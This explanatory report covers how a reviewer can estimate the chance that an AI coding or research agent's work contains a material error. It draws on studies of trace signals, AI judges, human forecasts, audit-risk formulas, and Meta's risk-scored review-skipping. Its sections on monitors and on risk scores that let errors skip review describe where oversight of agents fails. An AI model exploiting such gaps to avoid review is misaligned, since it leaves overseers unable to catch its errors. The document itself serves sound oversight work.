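That may be too cautious for a reviewer with one agent and many tasks, because an agent's longer runs did fail more often. The effect sizes in the study imply an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.78 for length alone, with a median of 0.69. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold it was 0.70, higher than for the same model's stated confidence in the earlier tests on SWE-Bench Pro. Length mostly reflects the difficulty of the task, so a reviewer who has already estimated how long the task would take a person should not count it as separate evidence. It also does little to distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.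 In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the length of a run so far had an AUROC of 0.50 for this during the first ten steps.

How an agent uses its steps seems more promising as a predictor at first. Across the 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). Agents that made more edits in their first ten steps tended to solve fewer (−0.78). Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs that begin with hasty edits.

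However, these correlations compare agents rather than individual runs. The same study found that each agent behaved similarly on simple and complex tasks. One always made its first edit immediately, and another always waited for about ten steps. An early first edit may therefore say more about which agent did the work than about whether the work is wrong. The correlations also have exceptions among agents. One agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on testing.

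### Token probabilities along the trace

The probability that a model gives to each token indicates how certain it was at each step, which the length of a run does not. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarised these probabilities across a run in 48 features, such as how certain the model was in its first and last steps, how much its certainty varied within a step, and how it changed from one step to the next. They then used a simple logistic model to convert the features into a chance of success.

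The table compares this method with two simpler ones on three sets of questions. SimpleQA has factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard questions from many fields. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Token probabilities, last step | Token probabilities, whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
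| SimpleQA | 0.66 (0.12) | 0.70 (0.10) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| GPQA | 0.59 (0.45) | 0.61 (0.42) | 0.71 (0.10) |
| HLE | 0.61 (0.66) | 0.60 (0.69) | 0.64 (0.03) |

Predictions from the whole trace ranked runs better than predictions from the last step in all three sets, though only slightly on HLE. The improvement in calibration is much larger, but the comparison partly favors the new method because, of the three methods, only that one was trained on recorded outcomes. Recalibrating the last-step probabilities lowered their error on GPQA from 0.42 to 0.14.

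Features of a run's first and last steps were most often the best single predictor of failure. They made up most of the useful features on GPQA, but on SimpleQA, instability within steps and changes between steps also helped. A reviewer who looks only for hesitation at the end of a trace could miss some signs of failure.

The method also transferred unevenly. Training on SimpleQA worked as well for HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as training on HotpotQA. On GPQA, the same model's AUROC fell to 0.63. When Zhang and colleagues trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and tested on HLE, the AUROC was as good as with direct training, but the calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. A predictor trained on different tasks can therefore rank work correctly but badly misestimate how much of it has failed.

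To test the method on work with more planning and tool use, the researchers trained it on seven sets of questions and applied it to GAIA. The calibration error was 0.12, better than the 0.14 they got by training on GAIA itself, but the AUROC was lower (0.65 against 0.69). The GAIA result is the most relevant here, and it is only modestly better than the AUROC of 0.61 from the last step alone. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with most closed models.

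### AI judges that read the trace

A reviewer can instead give the finished trace to another AI model and ask it to find mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested this on tasks that a Qwen3.6-27B agent had solved in two to six of eight runs. They gave four OpenAI models 47 failed runs and ten successful ones, without saying which were which, and asked each model to identify the first mistake or report none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did a similar exercise with 30 of the failed runs, using pages designed for a human annotator.

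| Judge | Found a mistake in failed runs | Found a mistake in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The newest OpenAI models missed almost no failures, but they also flagged most of the successful work. If six of twenty tasks had failed, GPT-6 Astra would flag about 17, leaving a reviewer with most of the tasks still to check. At the rates in the table, o3 would flag about nine, roughly half of them real failures. Opus 5.5 raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only ten successful runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

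Some of the objections to successful runs were probably correct, because an agent can make a mistake and then fix it. A reviewer might get more useful answers by asking whether the delivered work still contains a material error, although Shen and colleagues did not test this.

The judges were much worse at explaining why a run had failed. To find where each run went wrong, the researchers restarted the agent from many points in it, an average of 331 times per run, and measured how often the agent still succeeded. The four OpenAI judges gave 188 answers, of which only 7 named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. Of the steps they blamed that were tested, about two-thirds showed no fall at all. A judge's answer is therefore weak evidence about which part of a long run to examine.

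Seven of the 47 failed runs also showed no error message, failing test or other visible sign of trouble after the agent's first edit. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, the agents that fixed the wrong layer of the code likewise passed their own tests. A clean trace should lower a reviewer's estimate of the risk only to the extent that clean traces have gone with good work in her own records.

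## Can people tell which tasks an agent will get wrong?

Most reviewers have neither a trained predictor nor a long record of checked work, so they will estimate risk by judgment. People seem fairly good at predicting how an agent will fail, but they are worse at predicting how often, and they tend to assume that an agent is unlikely to get work wrong if they find that work easy themselves. Few studies directly test whether people can rank finished tasks by their chance of a material error, which is what a reviewer has to do.

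### Auditors' risk assessments

Auditors have assessed inherent risk for decades, so their results should be a good guide to how well people can predict errors. However, comparing their assessments with the misstatements they later find can overstate their accuracy, because they may search harder in accounts they rate as high risk. Suppose two accounts contain ten misstatements each. If an auditor finds eight in the account she rated high risk, and only three in the one she rated low risk because she searched it less, her assessments will look accurate even though the accounts were equally bad.

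Watts, who studies how auditors assess risk, told the Journal of Accountancy that much of the earlier research is experimental and may not match what happens in practice. Experiments with invented cases can show whether auditors agree with one another, but not whether their answers are right, because there are no real misstatements to compare the answers with.

How much people agree about risk depends partly on how narrow the question is. Buckless (1989) found that audit managers agreed more when they judged the risk for one audit objective, such as whether recorded sales really took place, than when they judged a whole account. A reviewer who asks colleagues for a second opinion will therefore probably get more consistent answers to "could this change refund the wrong amount?" than to "how risky is this change?" Colleagues who agree can still all be wrong, but if they disagree, at least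 one of them must be wrong.

Auditors also find it hard to think about inherent risk without thinking about controls. Messier, an accounting professor, reported in 2000 that auditors' assessments of inherent risk and control risk were positively correlated. He saw this as a sign that auditors know the two are related. *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?*, a small study, raises the possibility that auditors presume some controls are in place and so set inherent risk too low. A reviewer would make the same mistake if she judged the refund code less risky because she knew the company's tests would run on it later.

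### Generalising from a few answers

People usually form an opinion of an agent from a few results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

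For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Wrong answers affected them more than right ones. A statistical model the researchers trained on the judgments predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

The researchers then used this model to simulate people's beliefs about eight language models, and scored the beliefs against the real answers:

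score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the chance of success that a person expects, y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and scaled them to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the best score when doubting wrong answers and trusting right ones mattered equally, but the worst when α was 99, which suits a person who uses a model only if at least 99% sure that it will answer correctly. They concluded that large models can give people false confidence.

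The evidence that GPT-4 was worse than the others is weak, because the eight scores at that setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The level of the scores is more worrying, because with α at 99 the score is almost the same as the average doubt about questions the model got wrong. The simulated people therefore gave those questions about a 60% chance of success, whichever model was answering. In one real example, Llama-2 70B kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second puzzle right.

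*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. A reviewer who assumes this would trust an agent to write good letters because it had written good code.

Those studies used older models, but a single success can still be misleading. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded school maths questions from GSM8K and gave them to 21 models. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. However, the result for the original wording differed from the result for most wordings on only 3.4% of questions. One success is therefore decent evidence that a model can solve the same problem in ordinary wording, but weak evidence that it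 will never get it wrong. The models were probably well behind today's best, since the median one answered only 2.9% of a set of factual questions correctly.

Learning which tasks one agent gets wrong may not help a reviewer predict another agent's errors either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 coding tasks in unfamiliar codebases. Scores for the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six.

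In mathematics, models fail on much the same tasks. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on writing advanced mathematics in Lean. In 30 of the 36 pairs, the stronger model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. The contrast with coding may come partly from scoring, since the coding benchmark gives partial credit and the mathematics one does not. Either way, a reviewer who changes agents should check the new agent on a few old tasks before assuming it will fail on the same ones.

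### Tasks that people find easy

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported that the language models of the time made fewer errors on tasks that people found easier, but still made some at every level of difficulty. People naturally expect a system that can do hard tasks to do easy ones, so errors on easy tasks can surprise them.

The best current models have nearly closed that gap, at least on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

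Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Each of the five models got at least some answers right in every group, so they had at least some of the ability that each group required but did not always use it. Scores on the strict measure also varied widely between models, from 19% to 92% among the 12 that Kelly and colleagues highlight.

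These figures overstate how often a leading model fails at easy work in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. The test also excludes tasks with many steps, where an agent might notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it.

Knowing where the errors occurred is more useful to a reviewer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested current models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. If an agent read one figure from each of 400 scanned invoices and was right 97% of the time, it would misread about 12 of them. Copying numbers is dull work for a person, so a reviewer relying on intuition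 would probably give checking it a low priority.

People may make such misjudgments partly because they imagine how well a person would do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment concerned choices rather than errors, so it is only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

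How hard a task is for people still helps predict whether an agent will get it wrong when tasks vary widely in length, as METR's do, but it helps much less in deciding which of several short tasks is safe.

### Misjudging what AI has done

Working with AI every day does not necessarily correct a wrong impression of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks averaging two hours each. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid its use.

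On average, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

The slowdown estimate is out of date. In a follow-up with 57 developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, though both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers' impressions may still be too generous. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased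 the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

Both trials measured time, so they bear only indirectly on errors. An agent's mistakes can slow a developer down, but so can writing prompts and waiting for answers. The more relevant finding is that the developers' estimate hardly changed after months of direct experience. Each developer did a given task only one way, so nobody saw how long it would have taken the other way. A reviewer has a similar problem, because her impression of how good the agent is doesn't account for the errors she missed.

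People may still be able to rank tasks even when they misjudge the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and found that AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks. This suggests that developers can partly tell where AI helps, although the missing tasks make this weak evidence too.

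### Forecasting success on a particular task

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had twelve of the study's co-authors forecast how agents would do on two research projects. The forecasters knew how the agents worked but not what the research questions were. The researchers gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Each paper's authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

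| What the experts considered | Their forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A paper good enough to accept | Median chance of 30% | The reviewers rejected both |
| A lesser success, such as a result that impresses a reviewer | Median chance of 60% | A few findings interested the reviewers |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Both agents dropped ideas after small, weak tests |
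| A loop of errors the agent could not resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | The agents got past every technical barrier except one software bug |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers exceeded the page limit |

The experts underestimated the agents' engineering but correctly expected their judgment to be weak. Seven of the twelve named a lack of creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure, and the reviewers made much the same complaint. People's sense of an agent's technical limits may go out of date faster than their sense of its habits.

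Two papers are too few to show whether 30% was a good forecast. If it was right and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. The individual forecasts for acceptance ranged from 10% or less to 95%, so a reviewer who asked only one expert could have got a very low or very high forecast.

The natural benchmark for such forecasts is a simple rule, such as giving every task the agent's past failure rate. Studies that compare people with such a rule on the same agent tasks are hard to find. *rTaste* (2026) made a similar comparison using AI models, which predicted the outcomes of small experiments that AI agents had designed. The base rate from other topics gave a Brier score of 0.240, where lower is better. The agents that designed the experiments scored 0.192, and the average forecast of six AI judges, who read only the descriptions and the original research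 paper, scored 0.179. Forecasters who know the details of a task can therefore beat a base rate, and they may not need to have done the work themselves. Whether people would do as well is unknown.

### What to judge and what to count

Reviewers should estimate an agent's overall failure rate from work that has already been checked, because people's impressions of AI were wrong by a wide margin in METR's trial, and experience did not correct them. They should also use results, not intuition, to judge whether simple-looking work is safe to trust, especially if it involves images, and whether a new agent has the same weaknesses as the old one.

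Her judgment is more useful for working out what could go wrong in a particular task. She can notice that a request leaves out the fee for opened goods, or that an agent might skip a tedious comparison. Her judgment is also a better guide than any benchmark to how much an error would matter, because that depends on who will use the work and whether the company can undo the damage.

It is harder to say whether a person or a trained predictor should rank tasks by their chance of failure. Trained predictors rank unfamiliar kinds of work only modestly well, so a person who knows the company might match them. But human annotators expected quick fixes on 12 coding tasks that every agent failed. The reviewer can test herself by writing down a chance of failure for each task before she checks it, then comparing her Brier score with the score she would get by assigning every task the base rate of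 failure.

That test needs many results. If four of twenty tasks fail and her forecasts have an AUROC of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1, so her forecasts might be no better than chance. With 40 failures among 200 tasks, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.8. Until she has that many results, she can use her judgment to choose which tasks to check first, but not to adjust how many failures she expects in total.

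## How does a reviewer turn these signals into an estimate and a level of review?

A reviewer can start from the agent's past failure rate, adjust it for what she knows about the new task, and work out how many errors her review can acceptably miss. The example below applies this calculation to one task. Its figures are invented, although the size of the adjustments is informed by the studies described earlier.

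An agent has changed a shop's refund code to work with a new version of a payment library. The reviewer has carefully checked 200 earlier tasks by the same agent and found a material error in 56, so the base rate of failure is 28%. Most of those tasks would take a person about two hours, while this one would take about four.

### Adding up the signals

If the reviewer added 20 percentage points for every warning sign, her estimate could soon pass 100%. She can avoid this by working in log-odds:

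log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance of failure. A chance of 28% is −0.94 in log-odds, and adding 0.69 doubles the odds. To turn a total x back into a probability, she calculates 1 / (1 + e^−x).

| Signal | What the reviewer knows | Change in log-odds | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 56 failures in 200 tasks | Starts at −0.94 | 28% |
| Length | Four hours instead of two | +0.42 | 37% |
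| Novelty | The library is newer than the model's training data | +0.50 | 49% |
| Environment | The agent had no test copy of the payment system | +0.30 | 57% |
| Stated confidence | 85%, which recalibration corrects to 70% | +0.10 | 59% |

The adjustment for length comes from METR's logistic curve, which is a straight line on this scale. Doubling the length adds β × ln 2, or 0.42 with the slope of 0.6 used earlier. The adjustment for novelty is rougher. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gaps between public and private tasks ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in log-odds. The reviewer's record already consists of private code, so she adjusts only for the new library. For the environment, she counts the missing test copy as one extra factor on METR's messiness score, which adds roughly 0.3.

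The agent's confidence hardly changes the estimate. Past tasks with a stated confidence of 85% failed 30% of the time, close to the base rate of 28%. The reviewer adds only the difference between the log-odds of 30% and 28%, because adding the full log-odds of 30% would count the base rate twice.

### Signals that overlap

The total of 59% is right only if the signals are unrelated to one another, both among tasks that fail and among tasks that succeed.

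Suppose every four-hour task in the record touches many files, no shorter task does, and the four-hour tasks fail 37% of the time. A reviewer who adjusts for length and then again for the number of files counts the same failures twice and estimates 47%. The signals for the refund task overlap too. Its four hours include the time a person would spend learning the new library, and the agent may have had no test copy because the library was new.

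*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of overlap in predictions of which code changes would cause incidents at Amazon's Prime Video. The predictions were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged changes that are risky) and recall (the share of risky changes that the model flags). Predictions based only on features of the code itself, such as its complexity, scored 0.81, while those based only on the size of the change, such as lines added, scored 0.57. Using all the features together gave a score of 0.85, and leaving out the size measures made almost no difference.

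The simplest remedy is to use fewer signals. Engineers at Meta had almost 100 candidate features for predicting severe incidents, many of them closely correlated, and kept about a dozen by choosing one from each correlated group (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*). A few good signals can be enough. In the set of 17 models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, two labels available before the run, the task's difficulty grade and its field, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.826.

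A reviewer with a record can also treat the total as a score and recalibrate it, as she did with the agent's confidence. Suppose 32 of her past tasks each had adjustments totaling about 1.3, like the refund task, and 12 of them failed. Her estimate for the refund task then falls from 59% to 38%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 23% to 55%. Her guess of four hours could also be wrong, so she widens the range a little and records 38%, with a range of 20% to 60%.

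With more data, she could fit a logistic regression, which estimates all the adjustments together and so accounts for the overlap between correlated signals. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per signal, so her 56 failures would support about five signals. If she had no suitable record, she could calculate the estimate twice, once with only the largest adjustment and once with all of them, which gives 39% and 59% for the refund task.

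### From the estimate to a level of review

The chance of an error depends on how large an error has to be before it counts. *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, an older standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), observes that an account may be very unlikely to contain a huge misstatement but very likely to contain a tiny one. The reviewer should therefore decide what counts as a serious error before estimating how likely one is.

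She also has to consider how much harm an error would do. Suppose faulty refund code would cost the shop $20,000 before anyone noticed. At a 38% chance of failure, the expected loss before any checks is $7,600. A reply to a regulator with a 15% chance of a $100,000 error ranks higher because its expected loss is $15,000. A mailing list with a 40% chance of a $100 error has an expected loss of only $40.

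One way to bring harm into the audit risk model is through the target, the chance of an undetected error that the reviewer will accept. She might accept 5% for the refund code, 1% for the letter and 20% for the mailing list. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the current US standard on audit sampling, rearranges the model to show how much risk the final tests may leave. Without its extra term for other tests, the formula is

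allowed detection risk = target / (inherent risk × control risk)

Here inherent risk is only the chance of an error, since the target already reflects the harm.

Suppose the company's measurements show that its automated tests miss half of the agent's material errors, so control risk is 0.5. The target is 5%. If inherent risk is 0.2, the bottom of the reviewer's range, the maximum detection risk is 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.50, so she could miss half of the errors that get past the tests. If inherent risk is 0.6, the top of her range, the maximum falls to about 0.17, so she could miss only about one in six.

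To act on these figures, she needs to know what share of errors each kind of review misses. Suppose a quick read misses half, and a careful review in which she writes her own test cases misses 15%. The quick read is enough only if inherent risk is at the bottom of the range. The careful review would save an average of $700 more than the quick read if inherent risk is 0.2, $1,330 more if it is 0.38 and $2,100 more if it is 0.6. If the careful review takes two more hours of her time, it is probably worthwhile anywhere in the range, so she does not need a more precise estimate of inherent risk.

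### When a low estimate removes review

If the reviewer took the agent's stated confidence at face value, she could wrongly skip review. A stated confidence of 95% implies a 5% chance of failure, so the same formula gives an allowed detection risk of 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.5), or 2. A detection risk of 1 already means missing every error, so the target would seem to be met without review. But in the record used for recalibration, tasks with 95% confidence failed 16% of the time. Without review, 8% of these tasks would reach customers with a material error.

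With these tests and this target, the reviewer skips review whenever the estimate is below 10%. A small record can easily produce an estimate that low. The earlier record of three failures in 50 tasks gave 7.7%, although the true rate could have been as high as 16%. If the estimate was too low, nobody would find out, because the work would not be reviewed.

Auditors have a rule against skipping tests solely because they assess the risk as low. Although a note in AS 2315 says that a planned test may not be necessary when the other risks are low enough, the older US standard said auditors should not rely completely on their assessments of inherent and control risk where material misstatements could exist. They still had to test the accounts directly. The IAASB's staff guide to ISA 315 explains that the board reconsidered a similar requirement and kept it as a safeguard against imperfect risk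 assessment.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also warns that when software sends low-risk changes through a faster review, a high-risk change with a low score could miss the rigorous review it needs. The paper therefore recommends continuously monitoring how the software routes changes. For an agent's work, a sensible minimum is to look at every task that could do serious harm, whatever its score, and at a random sample of the rest.

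### Probabilities, bands or maximal risk

A probability is the most useful form of estimate if the reviewer has enough past results to support it. She can add up the probabilities for a queue to predict how many tasks in it contain serious errors, weigh each task's risk against the effort of checking it, and later compare her estimates with what reviews found. However, a figure like 38% looks more precise than it is, and people tend to forget the range of uncertainty around it. Probabilities are reasonable for common kinds of work once she has at least a hundred checked results from the current agent.

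Sorting tasks into ordered bands, such as low, medium and high risk, takes less data than estimating a percentage. Six failures in 30 tasks give a 95% interval of about 10% to 37% for the failure rate, which may be enough to choose a band but not to justify a specific percentage. If a company has only three levels of review, it makes no difference whether a task's risk is 34% or 38%. The IAASB's guide lets auditors use categories but does not prescribe any.

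Bands can also work when a score ranks tasks well but its probabilities are wrong. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some code changes skip human review. To skip it, many changes by AI tools must have a risk score in the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if the source has a strong safety record. The default for changes by people is the lowest 5%. Because these limits depend on rank, a new model that doubled the risk of every task would leave the ranking the same, and twice as many errors would skip review. Anyone who uses bands therefore has to keep counting the failures in each one.

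The most cautious policy is to assume inherent risk is at its maximum until evidence supports a lower figure. Under the older US standard, auditors were supposed to do this whenever assessing the risk would take more effort than it could save in testing, and they needed an appropriate basis for any lower figure. The best justification for this policy is that reviewers who know less about the risk then review more, not less. Under the current standard, PCAOB's *AS 1101*, auditors assess inherent risk from evidence, and *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?* notes that they no longer automatically set it at the maximum.

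If inherent risk is 1, control risk is 0.5 and the target is 5%, the reviewer can miss only one in ten of the errors that reach her. She has time to review only five of the twenty tasks that carefully, and assigning them all the same risk would not help her choose which five. Assuming the maximum inherent risk makes sense for a new agent, an unfamiliar kind of task, or rare work that could do great harm, such as the letter to the regulator.

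Meta combines this policy with its bands. Many of its AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one kind of change, such as removing unused code. People review a runbook's changes until it has gone 60 days without causing a production incident, has had few reverts and few rejections by people, and has reached a minimum number of accepted changes. A runbook that causes an incident can permanently lose its exemption from human review.

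### Risk scores for code changes

Meta has used risk scores since before agents wrote much of its code. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a production incident. Abreu and colleagues tested several versions on past changes by flagging the riskiest and counting how many severe incidents the flagged changes had caused. Flagging 10% of changes at random would catch 10% of these incidents on average.

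| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the best fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

Meta first used the scores to relax code freezes, periods such as holidays when developers could not release changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that the company blocked only 16% of changes during its winter 2023 freeze. Developers released 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, with 52% fewer outages. A comparison of two winters can't show how much of the drop in outages was due to the scores. Meta has since found 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run.

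RADAR goes further by letting some changes that pass its checks skip human review. Besides using the risk score, it applies fixed rules and has a language model read the code. By May 2026 it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

Much of that difference comes from selection, since RADAR is designed to pick safe changes. In the 2024 tests, the half of changes that the regression model rated safer caused about 15% of severe incidents, and the half that the best language model rated safer caused 11%. Their incident rate was therefore between a fifth and an eighth of the rate for the riskier half. RADAR's other checks exclude still more risky work, so its low incident rate doesn't show that automated review catches as many errors as a person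 would. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also report that safety held steady when Meta raised the limit from the lowest 25% of scores to the lowest 50%, but they publish rates only for the whole rollout, not separately for the periods before and after the increase.

Kurup and colleagues' results at Prime Video look stronger. About 5% of changes there cause incidents. Their best model had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.79, so out of 1,000 changes it would flag about 43, including 39 of the 50 risky ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model given six labelled examples, would catch as many but flag about 248. Newer language models may do better. The test included only 149 risky changes and mixed older and newer ones, so the trained model may also be less accurate on future changes.

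These scores predict incidents, which happen only when an error gets past the company's tests and reviewers, so they don't measure inherent risk. Multiplying such a score by control risk would count the tests twice. A score could also be low because human reviewers usually catch that kind of error, in which case removing them would raise the risk. Meta's experts looked for signs of this in the incidents that followed RADAR's reviews and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

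### Testing the estimates

A reviewer should write down each estimate before she sees the result, because once she knows a task contained a serious error, it will seem to have been risky all along. She should also record the signals she used, the agent's version and how carefully she reviewed the work. An error that the company's tests caught after hand-over still counts as a failure, because inherent risk is the risk before any controls are applied.

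Many outcomes will be missing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the coding agents' pull requests it examined. Another 23% had been reviewed only by other agents. Missing outcomes do little harm if they are random, but reviewers usually skip work they consider safe.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks. The reviewer rates 200 as high risk, checks them all and finds material errors in 60. She rates the other 800 as low risk and checks none of them, although 80 contain a material error. If she applies the error rate among the checked tasks to all 1,000, she will estimate 30%. If she counts every unchecked task as a success, she will estimate 6%. The true rate is 14%, and more than half of the tasks with errors are ones she rated low risk.

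A random sample of the low-risk tasks corrects this. If she checks 80 of the 800, she should find about eight failures. Each low-risk task had a one in ten chance of selection, so each failure she finds there stands for ten:

estimated failures = 60 / 1 + 8 / 0.1 = 140

That is 14% of the 1,000 tasks. The sample is small, so the true total could be from about 100 to 210, but the sample is still large enough to reveal a bad estimate. If she had given the low-risk tasks a 2% chance of failure, she would have expected one or two failures in the sample, so finding eight would show that her estimate was far too low.

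The reviewer has to choose the sample at random rather than pick tasks that look interesting or quick to check. She should review the sampled work as carefully as the high-risk work, ideally without knowing how she rated each task's risk, because people search harder where they expect to find errors.

This does not have to take extra time. With twenty tasks and time to check five, she could check the four riskiest and one chosen at random from the other sixteen. After 60 such queues, she would have checked 60 low-risk tasks. AS 2315 gives an example of testing a company's controls with a sample of also 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, she may conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5%, but two or more deviations could make the risk that it does unacceptably high.
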